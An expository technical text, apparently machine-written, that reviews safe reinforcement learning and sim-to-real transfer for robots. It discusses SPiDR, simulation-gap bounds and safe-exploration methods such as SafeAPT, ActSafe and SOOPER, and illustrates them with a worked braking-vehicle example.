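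The task was to cross a wooden pallet. The trained policy's average reward, based on the distance covered in 30 seconds, was 0.80 in simulation and 0.73 on the real rover. After two rounds of learning with ten real runs each, it rose to 0.85. The real runs corrected the simulator's estimate of the reward, but the rover tried only policies that the simulator had classified as safe.

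## Errors that no parameter setting can reproduce

Suppose an engineer has measured the road in the braking example and knows that μ is exactly 0.5. The simulator predicts that the vehicle will stop from 10 m/s in 10.2 m, 1.8 m short of the obstacle at 12 m. But the real brakes take 0.3 s to engage, a delay that the simulator omits. The vehicle covers 3 m before it begins to slow, needs 13.2 m to stop, and hits the obstacle at 3.4 m/s. Better friction measurements would not have prevented the crash, because the estimate of μ was already exact.

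Domain randomization doesn't help either. Suppose the engineer allows for a small measurement error by training the policy in a thousand copies of the simulator, with μ between 0.45 and 0.55. The simulated vehicle stops in 9.3 m to 11.3 m and never hits the obstacle. This is no evidence about the delay, because every copy uses the same equations, in which the brakes engage at once.

A much wider range would include a copy with μ = 0.386, which also needs 13.2 m to stop from 10 m/s. But as with the 0.2 s delay in the background section, the match holds at only one speed. At lower speeds, this copy underestimates the stopping distance. From 5 m/s it stops in 3.3 m, while the real vehicle needs 4.0 m.

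Simulators leave out many effects besides flexible limbs and sagging batteries. Aljalbout and colleagues list component wear, which changes the components' stiffness and the play in the joints, and human behaviour, since simulated people usually follow fixed patterns of movement. Simulators also introduce numerical errors because they advance time in small steps. If the braking simulator uses steps of 0.1 s and updates the speed before the position, the vehicle stops in 9.7 m instead of 10.2 m, even with the right equations and the right μ.

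Not every such error matters. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the gap between the simulated and real environments from the gap between a policy's results in the two, and only the second has to be small. For example, the brake delay would be harmless if the obstacle were 20 m away.

### How a policy can meet the budget only in simulation

Domain randomization averages the cost over simulated copies of the system, which can hide a high cost in some of them. But As and colleagues show that the real cost can exceed the budget even when every copy has the same cost and is close to reality.

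In their example, a system starts in one state and moves permanently to one of two others. One of these gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives 0 for both. The controller chooses between two actions, which differ only in the chance of reaching the rewarding state. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.05 in each probability, and a cost budget of 4.95.

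| Action | Chance in every simulator | Chance in reality | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.55 | 0.60 | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.55 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

The bold action earns more and just meets the budget in simulation, so the learner always chooses it. In reality, only the cautious action is within the budget. The learner will often end up at the edge of the budget, because it accepts more cost whenever that brings more reward. There, even a slight underestimate of the cost puts the policy over the limit. In this example the excess is nine times the error in the probability, so it shrinks to zero as the error does.

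### SPiDR's bound and penalty

As and colleagues' method, SPiDR, tries to create the missing slack where the simulator is least reliable. It starts from a bound on the real cost C\*(π) of a policy π:

C\*(π) ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average of W(p_ξ, p\*)

Here p_ξ is the simulator with parameters ξ, p\* is the real system, and W is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions over the next state. L is the most the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit of distance. The average of W is over the simulator's parameters and the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation.

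The proof compares runs that follow the simulator for the first few steps and the real system after that. Moving the switch one step later replaces one real transition with a simulated one. This shifts the next state by W on average, so it changes the expected future cost by at most L × W. The bound is the sum of these changes, discounted, over all steps. If γ is 0.99, L is 2 per metre and the simulator's predictions are off by an average of 1 cm per step, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by at most 1.98. A simulated cost of up to 8.02 therefore keeps the real cost within a budget of 10.

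The bound requires L to be finite. A cost of 1 for any collision can violate this requirement, since a difference of a millimetre may determine whether the vehicle touches the obstacle. Impact energy is a better-behaved cost because it rises steadily from zero with the distance by which the vehicle fails to stop in time.

The policy can lower the second term of the bound by avoiding states where the simulator is inaccurate. As and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the cost of each step, proportional to the largest W over all the parameter settings. They prove that a policy within the budget under this penalised cost is also within the budget in reality. (The paper's penalty for each step includes the factor 1/(1 − γ), which counts the accumulation over time twice. The guarantee still holds, but it is more cautious than it needs to be.)

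Nobody can compute this penalty from simulation alone. W compares the simulator with the real dynamics, which the learner has never seen, and L also depends on them. SPiDR replaces the penalty with a quantity that the simulator can supply, the disagreement between its own randomized copies:

v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s′₁ⱼ, …, s′ₙⱼ)

penalised cost = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

The n copies each predict a next state from the same state s and action a, and s′ᵢⱼ is the jth component of the ith prediction. Training works as follows:

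1. Draw many parameter settings at random, as in ordinary domain randomization. For each of them, draw another n settings to form an ensemble.
2. Let the policy choose an action in the current state, and compute the next state with the main simulator.
3. Compute the next state with each member of the ensemble as well, starting from the same state and action.
4. Add up the variances of these predictions to get v, and record the penalised cost instead of the ordinary one.
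5. Continue from the next state that the main simulator produced.
6. Train the policy on the recorded runs with any algorithm for constrained problems.

Only the recorded cost differs from ordinary domain randomization, so engineers can add SPiDR to an existing training program.

In the braking example, suppose μ is again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. In 0.1 s of full braking, the copies lose between 0.29 and 0.78 m/s, which gives a variance of 0.020. When the vehicle coasts, or brakes so gently that the tyres grip even on the slipperiest road, all the copies agree, so the variance is zero. The penalty therefore favours policies that brake early and gently, which is sensible on a road of unknown friction. However, v depends on the units, because it adds up variances of speeds, positions and angles. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres would multiply their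 contribution by 10,000.

### When disagreement can stand in for the real error

The copies' disagreement with one another is not the same as their distance from reality. As and colleagues prove a link between the two. With high probability,

largest W ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where C₁ to C₄ don't depend on n, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof makes three assumptions.

The first is that reality lies close to the mixture of all the randomized simulators, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε. This divergence is infinite if the real system can reach a next state that has zero probability under the mixture, as happens with the brake delay. After 0.1 s of full braking from 10 m/s, the simulated speeds lie between 9.2 and 9.7 m/s for μ between 0.3 and 0.8, but the real vehicle is still travelling at 10 m/s. Adding random noise to the simulator would make the divergence finite,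 but it could still be very large.

The proof also assumes that the distance between two states has a maximum, which is reasonable for most robots. Finally, it assumes that the average distance of the copies' predictions from their mean is always at least c₃. The braking simulator violates this assumption because its copies make identical predictions when the vehicle coasts. Real systems have noise, so As and colleagues consider the assumption mild, but the predictions come from simulators, which often have none. An engineer can satisfy the assumption by adding noise to the copies, but this noise carries no information about the brakes.

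The term C₂ε stands for a mismatch that v doesn't measure. Under the third assumption, v is at least c₃², so a large enough λ covers this term too. The required λ depends on ε, and therefore on how far the simulators are from reality.

The last two terms shrink as the ensemble grows, but they are still very large at practical ensemble sizes. With the constants in the proof, 95% confidence and eight copies, the square-root term alone is about 2.5 times the largest distance between any two states, even in a system with only two states. Since W can never exceed that distance, the bound is true but useless in this case, and it gets looser with more states. As and colleagues offer the theorem as intuition for their design and rely on experiments to justify using λv in place of the true penalty.

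### Trials on a race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots, using policies trained entirely in simulation. One was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for less than a crash. In five trials on the real car, SPiDR kept the cost within the limit. Domain randomization had met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real car. It also earned less reward than SPiDR, because its faster policies often overshot the target.

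The second robot was a Unitree Go1 quadruped that followed commands to walk and turn. Each step counted as 1 toward the safety limit if any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, because excessive joint motion can make the legs collide. In ten real trials, SPiDR again met the limit and domain randomization did not. The two methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to reality, so SPiDR's added caution did not noticeably worsen the walking. The result was the same when As and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm with PPO, which is widely used in robotics.

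They also compared SPiDR with RAMU, the method that puts extra weight on bad models. RAMU followed the commands in about 12% of the trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. RAMU was at a disadvantage because it trained only in the nominal simulator, with its default settings. As and colleagues suggest that it might transfer better if combined with domain randomization.

Six simulated tasks gave a more controlled test. In five of them, the test environment changed properties that had been fixed during training, such as the length of a pole, the density of a robot's torso or the damping of a joint. A property that never varies in training is effectively missing from the learner's parameter list. The sixth task was a simulated version of the race car, in which the training model left out the interaction between tyres and ground, while the test model included tyre forces and a detailed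 motor. SPiDR met the cost limit on all six tasks. Domain randomization and training in the nominal simulator met it on none, and on the race car SPiDR was the only method that met it. The race car result is the most direct evidence that SPiDR can protect against structural error, because no setting of the training model's parameters produces tyre forces.

The race car experiment also showed that wider randomization does not always solve the problem. When As and colleagues widened the throttle parameter's range in simulation from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, domain randomization still exceeded the limit.

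A separate experiment varied the ensemble size from 1 to 128 on three of the tasks, with two-legged, four-legged and humanoid robots. Eight copies were enough to stay within the limit on all three. Training was only slightly slower with up to 32 copies, because a graphics processor runs them in parallel.

As and colleagues also checked whether the penalty was large enough to cover the difference between training and test costs. It was on all six tasks, though only barely on the humanoid.

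### The error that all the copies share

SPiDR's penalty can miss errors that all copies of the simulator share. If μ is known to be 0.5, every copy of the braking simulator predicts the same next state, so v is zero everywhere, even where that prediction is wrong. Increasing λ doesn't help, because the penalty is λ times v and so remains zero.

The example with the bold and cautious actions has a related problem. All its simulators are identical, so v reflects only the randomness of the outcome. If the two final states are one unit apart, v is 0.2475 for the bold action and 0.25 for the cautious one. The cautious action therefore gets a slightly higher penalty, even though it is the safe one.

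As and colleagues don't claim to handle arbitrary errors. Their guarantee assumes a bounded gap, and the argument for v applies mainly when reality is close to the simulated systems. They consider these conditions realistic because policies trained in current simulators have already worked on several kinds of real robot without further training. They can also point to the race car results, where SPiDR met the limit even though the training model left out important physics.

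One plausible explanation for those results is that unknown parameters and missing physics often matter in the same situations. At high speed, a small change in a car's throttle response has large effects, and so does tyre slip. A policy that slows down because the throttle response is uncertain is therefore also safer if the tyres slip. Slowing down would also help the braking vehicle, which can stop within 12 m despite the 0.3 s delay if it approaches at 9.4 m/s or less. But the simulator cannot confirm that this overlap exists in a particular machine, so the engineer needs some other reason to expect it.

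Choosing λ raises a similar difficulty. As and colleagues first measure the typical size of v in simulation, then pick a range of λ for which the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost of a step. They then test policies on the real system, starting with the largest λ and reducing it until the real cost comes close to the budget.

This last step uses real data, although the method is meant to be safe without any. As and colleagues reply that the first run is safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that later runs only improve performance. They suggest choosing the initial value from prior knowledge, such as how faithful the simulator is. This is reasonable for an engineer who has such knowledge, but it makes the safety of the first run depend on a human judgement about the size of the error. On the race car, they tested values of λ from 45 to 65, and 45 was enough to meet the limit.

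A simpler alternative is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. As and colleagues tried this on the real race car, with simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the real cost, but it stayed above the limit. With a budget of 0, the algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. As and colleagues add that a smaller budget requires the same caution in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate.

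Uniform caution has the advantage that it doesn't depend on disagreement between the copies. If the braking policy had to stop at least 3 m short of every obstacle in simulation, it would be safe at 10 m/s despite the missing delay. But the engineer would still have to choose the 3 m margin without having measured the delay.

Another approach is to use copies that don't all share the same equations. The newsletter article *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* describes PolySim, a 2025 method that trains a humanoid robot in several physics engines at once. The engines model contact, friction and joints differently, and the trained policy worked on a real Unitree G1 without further adjustment. Training in several engines exposes errors that one engine makes and another doesn't, but it wouldn't reveal the brake delay unless at least one engine included it.

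### Measuring the error with data

Other researchers measure the discrepancy directly. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model with a more detailed system that they can sample. For each component i of the state, they look for a function γᵢ (unrelated to the discount factor) such that

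| average next state of the detailed system − next state of the model | ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

for every state x and control input u. A controller designed for the simple model can then treat γᵢ as the size of a disturbance that it has to withstand.

They choose a grid of states so dense that every state lies within a distance ε of a grid point. At each grid point, they apply every possible input many times and average the results. They then fit the lowest function of a chosen form that lies above all the measured differences, plus a margin for sampling error. To extend the bound to the states between the grid points, they assume that the model, the detailed system and the fitted function are all smooth, meaning that each changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. The final bound is

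γᵢ(x, u) = fitted function + Lᵢε + δᵢ

where Lᵢ is the sum of the three maximum rates of change and δᵢ is another margin for sampling error.

Smoothness is a strong assumption. If a road changes abruptly from dry asphalt to ice between two grid points, the measurements at both points may look normal. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate the rates of change from data, so their estimates would miss the ice too.

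The method also needs a lot of data. For a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with three state variables, it used 1,000 runs of the detailed system for every sampled pair of state and input, which took 8.7 hours. Halving the grid spacing would multiply the number of states by eight. A quadruped has dozens of state variables, so a dense grid would be infeasible.

In the TurtleBot test, an earlier controller that ignored randomness had collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result, because it covers only the average trajectory. If half the runs pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may go straight through it, and an average that stays in the middle of a corridor may hide collisions with both walls. Sangeerth and colleagues report a confidence of 95.95% in the guarantee. (The numbers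 printed in the paper don't quite fit together. With its stated variance bounds, its own formula gives a confidence of about 57%.)

The detailed system in these tests was itself a simulator, Gazebo, so the method shows how far the mathematical model is from Gazebo. The paper assumes that Gazebo is close to reality and leaves measurements on real systems to future work. Running 1,000 repetitions from each of many exact starting states would be far harder on a real system.

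The brake delay creates another difficulty if the state consists only of speed and distance. Suppose each measurement begins when the brakes go on. In the first 0.1 s, the model predicts that the vehicle slows by 0.49 m/s, but the real vehicle does not slow. The measured error is the same at every speed above 0.49 m/s, so the bound allows for brakes that never work, and no controller can guarantee a stop. To make the bound useful, the engineer has to add the time since the brakes went on to the state.

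Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Misspecified Simulator*, use the discrepancy to correct the training signal. They argue that earlier methods rely on the simulator only where its transitions match the real ones. If the simulator is poor, this region may contain no safe behaviour to learn from. They show that the resulting loss of performance has no upper limit.

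Xue and colleagues' method, DASaR, also learns from simulated transitions that don't match reality, but changes the rewards and costs attached to them. It uses an *inverse dynamics* model, which takes two successive states and infers the action that leads from one to the other. The changes are meant to make the simulated estimates of future reward and cost agree with the real ones. The corrected cost estimates may still be too low, so DASaR raises them where it is uncertain. Xue and colleagues report a good balance of safety and reward across several kinds of mismatch. Some mismatches would be hard for any inverse model, though. In the first 0.3 s of braking, no action makes the real vehicle slow down as the simulated one does, so there is no correct action to infer.

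*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (2024) corrects the dynamics model instead. Its method, SafeDPA, learns a policy and the model in simulation, then adjusts the model with a small number of real samples.

A few real samples can be enough when the error shows up in harmless situations. A brake delay shows up whenever the driver presses the brake pedal, whereas friction becomes visible only when the tyres are close to slipping. One gentle stop from 5 m/s on an empty road would reveal the full 0.3 s delay, provided that the learned model includes the time since the brakes were applied.

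## Learning the dynamics without unsafe trials

One gentle stop at 2 m/s² can reveal a missing brake delay, but it doesn't rule out any value of μ between 0.3 and 0.8. To learn more about friction, the vehicle has to brake hard enough to use all the available grip, and doing so 12 m from an obstacle may end in a collision. Knowing μ would let the engineer rule out a collision, but μ is what the test is meant to measure. *Safe exploration* is the problem of how a learner can gather data about an unknown system without causing accidents.

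A way out exists if some informative action is safe under every model that remains possible. A full stop that begins with more than 17.0 m of free road is safe for every μ between 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose the vehicle makes such a stop and its sensors measure a deceleration of 5.0 m/s², with an error of at most 0.5. Then μ lies between 0.46 and 0.56, and the worst stopping distance from 10 m/s falls from 17.0 m to 11.1 m. Braking 12 m before an obstacle, which was unacceptable before the test, is now acceptable. (If 0.5 is only the standard deviation of the error, the deceleration could easily be 4.0 m/s². The vehicle would then need 12.5 m, and the test would not have settled the matter.)

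The result also applies only to roads with the same friction. Baumann and Schön (2024), in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, treat frozen, wet and dry surfaces as separate *contexts* that a robot can't measure directly. They assume the engineer can supply one policy that is safe in every context, but admit that it may perform terribly; a mobile robot, for example, might barely move. When a sensor such as a thermometer or camera leaves the context uncertain, the robot runs this policy and compares the resulting motion with recordings from known contexts. The braking vehicle would likewise have to return to the 17.0 m rule on every new road until it had recognised the surface.

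### Growing a region of safe actions

Some machines have an action that is safe but wasteful. In a data centre, running the fans and the cooling water near their maximum costs a lot of energy but keeps the air cold. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, a Google project, start from such a *nominal action* and explore around it. They assume linear dynamics:

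next state = Ax + Bu + noise

Here x is a list of quantities such as air temperatures, u contains the fan speed and water flow, and the matrices A and B are unknown. The method repeats four steps:

1. Fit A and B to the data so far, and compute a distance ε such that the true matrices lie within ε of the estimates with 95% confidence.
2. Take a ball of actions with radius δ around the nominal action. Search for the matrices within ε, and the sequence of actions within the ball, that push a monitored temperature highest during a run.
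3. If the temperature stays below its limit, double δ and search again. Once a radius fails, narrow down the largest one that passes.
4. Run random actions from this ball and add the results to the data.

As the data accumulate, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded steps, so the ball can grow.

Step 2 has to cover whole runs because an action can be harmless now and still make a later violation unavoidable. In an example by Lu and colleagues, a monitored quantity must stay below 1. At each step it halves, then gains whatever entered a second, unmonitored quantity one step earlier. The monitored quantity is like the temperature of a room at the end of a long heating pipe. The room starts at 0.5, and the controller puts 1 unit of heat into the pipe. One step later the room is at 0.25, well below the limit. After another step it is at 1.125, and nothing the controller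 does in between can prevent this.

The tests used a simulated fan coil, a unit that cools the air over part of the data centre floor, with five state variables and two controls. In the first test, the estimates of A and B were exactly right and only the assumed error ε varied. Once ε exceeded 2.15% of the size of the true matrices, the safe ball shrank to the nominal action alone. The algorithm then couldn't safely collect the data it needed to reduce ε, because holding the action constant doesn't reveal what each control does. It therefore also needs a small ball of actions that is safe from the outset, with a radius of 0.1 in the experiments, which is a stronger requirement than one safe action.

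A second test compared a single growing ball with up to 14 balls, whose centres the program chose on the edges of existing ones. After 20,000 steps, ε had fallen to 0.022 with 14 balls and to 0.031 with one. The actual errors were four to five times smaller, so the method was more cautious than necessary. At 30 seconds a step, 20,000 steps take about 166 hours on one fan coil, though a data centre could explore with several of its many coils at once. Both tests checked only that the average temperature stayed within its limit.

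### Choosing where each trial starts

The search in step 2 starts from a random guess and climbs towards a bad case, so it may miss the worst case and accept a ball that is too large. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, make this criticism and restrict the problem to one they can solve exactly. Their system has either no control input or a fixed controller, so the experimenter chooses only the state in which each trial starts.

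Let S be the safe region and U₀ the set of dynamics considered possible at the start. After k trials, U_k contains the members of U₀ that agree with everything observed. A starting state x is safe for the next trial if

x, f(x), f(f(x)), … stay in S for T steps, for every f in U_k

Each trial can only remove models from U_k, so the set of safe starting states can only grow. The system has been learned when all remaining models make nearly the same predictions.

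In one of their examples, two quantities must both stay between 1 and 3. Their next values are found by multiplying them by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, with diagonal entries between 1 and 2 and other entries between 0 and 1. At first, the only safe starting state is (1, 1), because the largest possible matrix turns it into (3, 3) and would push any larger state out of bounds. Suppose the system moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The first row of the matrix must then be (1, 0) and the second (a, 2 − a), where a is still unknown. The state (2, 1) is now safe too, because it leads to (2, 2 + a) and a is at most 1. If the second quantity becomes 3 from there, then a = 1. A plan fixed in advance could only have used (1, 1), so it could not have determined a.

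The example is also fragile. If one diagonal entry could be as high as 2.1, even (1, 1) might lead to 3.1. No starting state would be safe, so nobody could learn the system safely.

For linear systems with n state variables, Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that uses one-step trials and either finds the true dynamics in at most n trials or proves that no safe sequence of such trials can. Learning the dynamics usually takes n trials even without a safety requirement, so requiring safety either adds no trials or makes learning impossible. The algorithm uses linear programs, which computers can solve quickly and exactly. One-step trials yield the most information for a given risk, so if they can't succeed, longer trials can't either.

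Safety can still rule out starting states that the experimenter would prefer. The algorithm lets the experimenter give each starting state a score, where lower is better, and picks the safe state with the lowest score for each trial. In a test with four state variables, each entry of the matrix was known only to lie between −4 and 4, and every variable had to stay between −1 and 1. The absolute values of the first starting state's four coordinates could therefore add up to at most 0.25. In 100 random versions, the algorithm always found the true matrix in four trials. Its total score averaged −1.22, compared with −0.77 for a method that chose all four starting states in advance. Even with perfect knowledge of the matrix, the average could not have been below −3.18.

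The exact results for one-step trials extend to bounded noise and some nonlinear systems. But a one-step guarantee is of little use for a machine that keeps moving after the first step, as the heating pipe example shows. Ahmadi and colleagues also study trials of unlimited length, for which they can compute only part of the safe set.

### Getting back for the next trial

Choosing each starting state assumes that someone can put the system there, which is easy for a pendulum on a bench but hard for a drone in the air. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety requires a way back. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) sets a similar requirement for every trial, which must stay in the safe region and end in a *reset region*, from which the system can return to its usual starting conditions.

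They describe a control by a few adjustable numbers θ, such as the directions in which a robot accelerates. The learner begins with at least one control that is known to be safe and to end where a reset is possible. It runs each chosen control many times, because the dynamics are random, and estimates how likely the system is to be in the safe region and in the reset region at each time. It then extends these estimates to similar controls. A new control is admissible if

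estimated safety − β_s σ(θ, t) ≥ 1 − ε at every time t up to the end

estimated chance of reset − β_r σ(θ, T) ≥ 1 − ξ at the end time T

where σ is the uncertainty of the estimates, and β_s and β_r set how cautious the learner is. Among the admissible controls, the learner picks the one with the largest σ, and it stops when σ is small for all of them.

Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every chosen control meets both limits. The first limit applies to each moment separately, so the chance that a run is unsafe at some point can exceed ε. With ε = 0.1, a tenth of the runs could leave the safe region in the first second and come back, a different tenth could do so in the next second, and so on. After ten seconds, every run would have been unsafe at some point, although 90% were safe at any given moment.

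The theorem also requires a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, N controls may each need a number of runs proportional to N³, so trying ten times as many controls could require a thousand times as many runs of each.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle moving in a plane, with random disturbances that were strongest in one area. The learned model then predicted the safety of 1,000 randomly chosen controls. With ε and ξ at 0.1, the mean squared error was 0.70, whereas predicting 50% every time would give an error of at most 0.25. Without safety limits, the error was 0.002. Much of the difference probably comes from controls that the cautious learner never explored, because its estimates drift towards zero far from the data, so it treats those controls as unsafe. The theorem guarantees accuracy only for the admissible controls, but under strict limits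 the learner still failed to learn most of what the vehicle could safely do.

### Starting from simulated policies

The methods so far learn almost everything from the real system. Using a simulator to identify policies worth trying can shorten this process. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) first builds a large collection of policies in simulation. For a robot arm that hits a hockey puck, it divides the table into cells and looks for a policy that sends the puck to each cell. It runs every candidate under several values of the unknown parameters and uses the worst result as the policy's safety score. If two policies reach the same cell, it keeps the one with the better score.

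On the real robot, two *Gaussian processes* predict the reward and the safety score of each policy. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a best guess and a standard deviation for every input. Here the best guesses start at the simulated values, and each real trial corrects them for policies with similar outcomes. Before each trial, the program discards every policy for which

predicted safety − κ × standard deviation < λ

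where λ is the lowest acceptable safety score. It then tries the remaining policy with the highest expected improvement in reward. If the Gaussian process is accurate, κ = 2 limits the chance of a violation to 2.3% per trial. Over 20 independent trials at that limit, the chance of at least one violation would be 37%.

In one simulated test, a spacecraft had to hover 100 m above an asteroid of unknown gravity without ever dropping below 40 m. It hovered at about 200 m in its first trial and then lower over the following trials. In the hockey task, a puck with an unknown friction coefficient had to stay at least 10 cm from the edge of the playing surface. The table shows the average number of violations per experiment for SafeAPT and three alternatives. The first alternative uses the simulated safety scores without correcting them, the second builds its policies with only one setting of the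 simulator's parameters, and the third searches without a collection of simulated policies.

| Task | Trials | SafeAPT | Uncorrected scores | One setting | No collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid (simulated) | 20 | 0.00 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| Reaching arm (simulated) | 20 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Hockey (simulated) | 20 | 0.07 | 15.73 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| Hockey (real Kuka arm) | 15 | 0.00 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.72 |

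SafeAPT had no violations in eight experiments on the real arm and reached an average reward of 0.97 out of 1. The search without simulated policies was the safest alternative on the real arm, but its average reward before any violation was only 0.43. The column for uncorrected scores shows the risk of relying on simulated safety alone, even when the scores come from the worst of several simulated conditions.

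As Kaushik and colleagues state, the 2.3% limit fails if the Gaussian process is wrong about the real robot. The reaching arm had five violations in 300 trials. The researchers also tuned the Gaussian processes' settings by transferring policies from one simulation to another, so the standard deviations reflect differences between simulators.

### Exploring to enlarge the safe set

A learner that only pursues reward may never learn that better policies are safe. Suppose the braking vehicle earns reward for a smooth ride and may use only policies that are safe for every possible μ. It will brake early and gently, which reveals nothing about μ, so it will always have to brake early. Braking hard early earns less reward, but it is the only way to show that later braking is safe.

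ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) separates learning into two stages. It starts with at least one safe policy and a statistical model of the dynamics, which gives a best guess and an uncertainty for every state and action. In the first stage, it ignores the task and considers only policies whose expected cost stays within the budget under every plausible model. It runs the one whose states and actions have the greatest total uncertainty. The data shrink the set of plausible models, so more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, the second stage looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that now qualify.

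ActSafe's theory requires smooth dynamics with a known limit on their complexity. With high probability, every episode then stays within the budget in expectation, and the final policy is close to the best one that can be reached by enlarging the safe set step by step. ActSafe would not find a better policy if reaching it meant passing through unsafe ones. The bound on the number of episodes needed contains a factor of T⁶, where T is the episode length, so doubling T multiplies the bound by at least 64.

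In simulated tests with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe modeled the dynamics with Gaussian processes and received no penalties for unsafe behavior in ten episodes of exploration. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty did receive penalties, although it ended with a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. This version had far fewer safety violations than three other methods, but still had some.

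The first stage of ActSafe may perform arbitrarily badly at the task, which is expensive on a machine that is supposed to be working. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine the two stages in a method called SOOPER. It needs a *prior policy*, which is safe but may be slow, and which the engineer can train in a simulator or on old recordings. A new policy controls the real system, and the prior policy takes over when the budget is in danger. Before each action a in state s, the program checks whether

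cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the system takes action a and then follows the prior policy. With a budget of 5, a cost so far of 2 and no discounting, an action with Q = 2.5 goes ahead, while one with Q = 3.2 causes the prior policy to take over. To make Q pessimistic, the program adds a penalty to the cost of each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty. As the data reduce the uncertainty, Q falls and the new policy stays in control for longer. In the braking example, the latest point at which the prior policy must take over would move from 17.0 m to 11.1 m before the obstacle once the test had measured the friction.

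SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still have earned. The learner therefore avoids triggering the prior policy wherever it can do better itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states replaces ActSafe's separate first stage. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the budget in expectation. They also bound the total reward lost during learning relative to the best policy. For sufficiently regular dynamics, this total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

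SOOPER was compared with three other algorithms on five simulated tasks in which the dynamics changed after the prior policy had been trained. It stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five, and no other algorithm that did so earned clearly more reward. SOOPER was also trained on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, using a prior policy from a simulator. In five repetitions, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

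### What each method takes for granted

All of these methods need a safe starting point and a limit on how much the unknown parts of the system can vary. For example, one successful stop from 17 m does not prove that a stop from 16 m will succeed unless the engineer knows something about the physics that connects them.

| Method | Required before the first trial | What the guarantee limits | Real hardware in the tests |
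|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | a small region of safe actions; linear dynamics | violations during a run | none |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | a set that contains the true dynamics; free choice of starting state | any violation within T steps | none |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | one control that is safe and allows a reset; a limit on how abruptly outcomes change | probability of being unsafe at each moment | none |
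| SafeAPT | a simulator with a realistic range of parameters; accurate Gaussian processes | probability of a violation in each trial | robot arm |
| ActSafe | one safe policy; smooth dynamics of limited complexity | expected cost of each episode | none |
| SOOPER | a prior policy that is safe for all plausible dynamics; smooth dynamics of limited complexity | expected cost of each episode | race car |

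SOOPER requires the prior policy's expected future cost in every state to be no higher than that of the best policy for the task. A policy that is safe from the usual starting point but recovers poorly from a skid would not meet this requirement, and SOOPER would need the prior policy after a skid. The prior policy can come from methods such as SPiDR.

ActSafe's requirement is weaker in theory, but As and colleagues could not meet it in the camera tasks. A neural network with random initial weights provides no information about which policies are safe, so they allowed a warm-up period of 200,000 steps during which violations did not count. They compare this to collecting the first data in a controlled or supervised setting and point out that it made up less than 5% of all the data, but on a real vehicle these steps would be the most dangerous.

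### When the first "safe" trial is not safe

Suppose the brakes take 0.3 s to engage and the engineer doesn't know it. The test at the start of this section is then no longer safe for every μ. If the vehicle has 17.5 m of free road and μ is 0.3, it needs 20.0 m to stop and is still moving at 3.8 m/s when it reaches the end of the free road.

A test can succeed even if the assumption is wrong. With the delay, the vehicle still stops within 17.5 m whenever μ is above 0.35, so if all values between 0.3 and 0.8 are equally likely, the unsafe test succeeds about nine times out of ten. The measurements may also look normal. If μ is really 0.5, an engineer who ignores the delay calculates a μ of 0.39, well within the expected range. Only on the most slippery roads would the result fall below 0.3 and contradict every model in the set. In Ahmadi and colleagues' notation, U_k would then be empty. Under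 their definition, taken literally, every starting state in S would count as safe, because no model remains under which a trial could fail. A practical program therefore has to raise an alarm and stop when the set is empty.

The methods respond differently when their initial assumptions are wrong. SafeAPT can correct itself, but only after a violation, which lowers the predicted safety of similar policies. In tests on the real arm, when the simulated policies came from a single setting of the parameters, the arm broke the safety limit an average of three times in 15 trials, even though SafeAPT kept learning from violations.

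Other methods never remove a control or policy from the initial safe set. Brogat-Motte and colleagues define the admissible controls as the initial ones plus those that pass the two tests, so an initial control stays admissible even if the data show that it is dangerous. The theoretical version of ActSafe also only adds policies to its safe set, but the practical version recalculates the set from the current model and can drop a policy that turns out to be unsafe.

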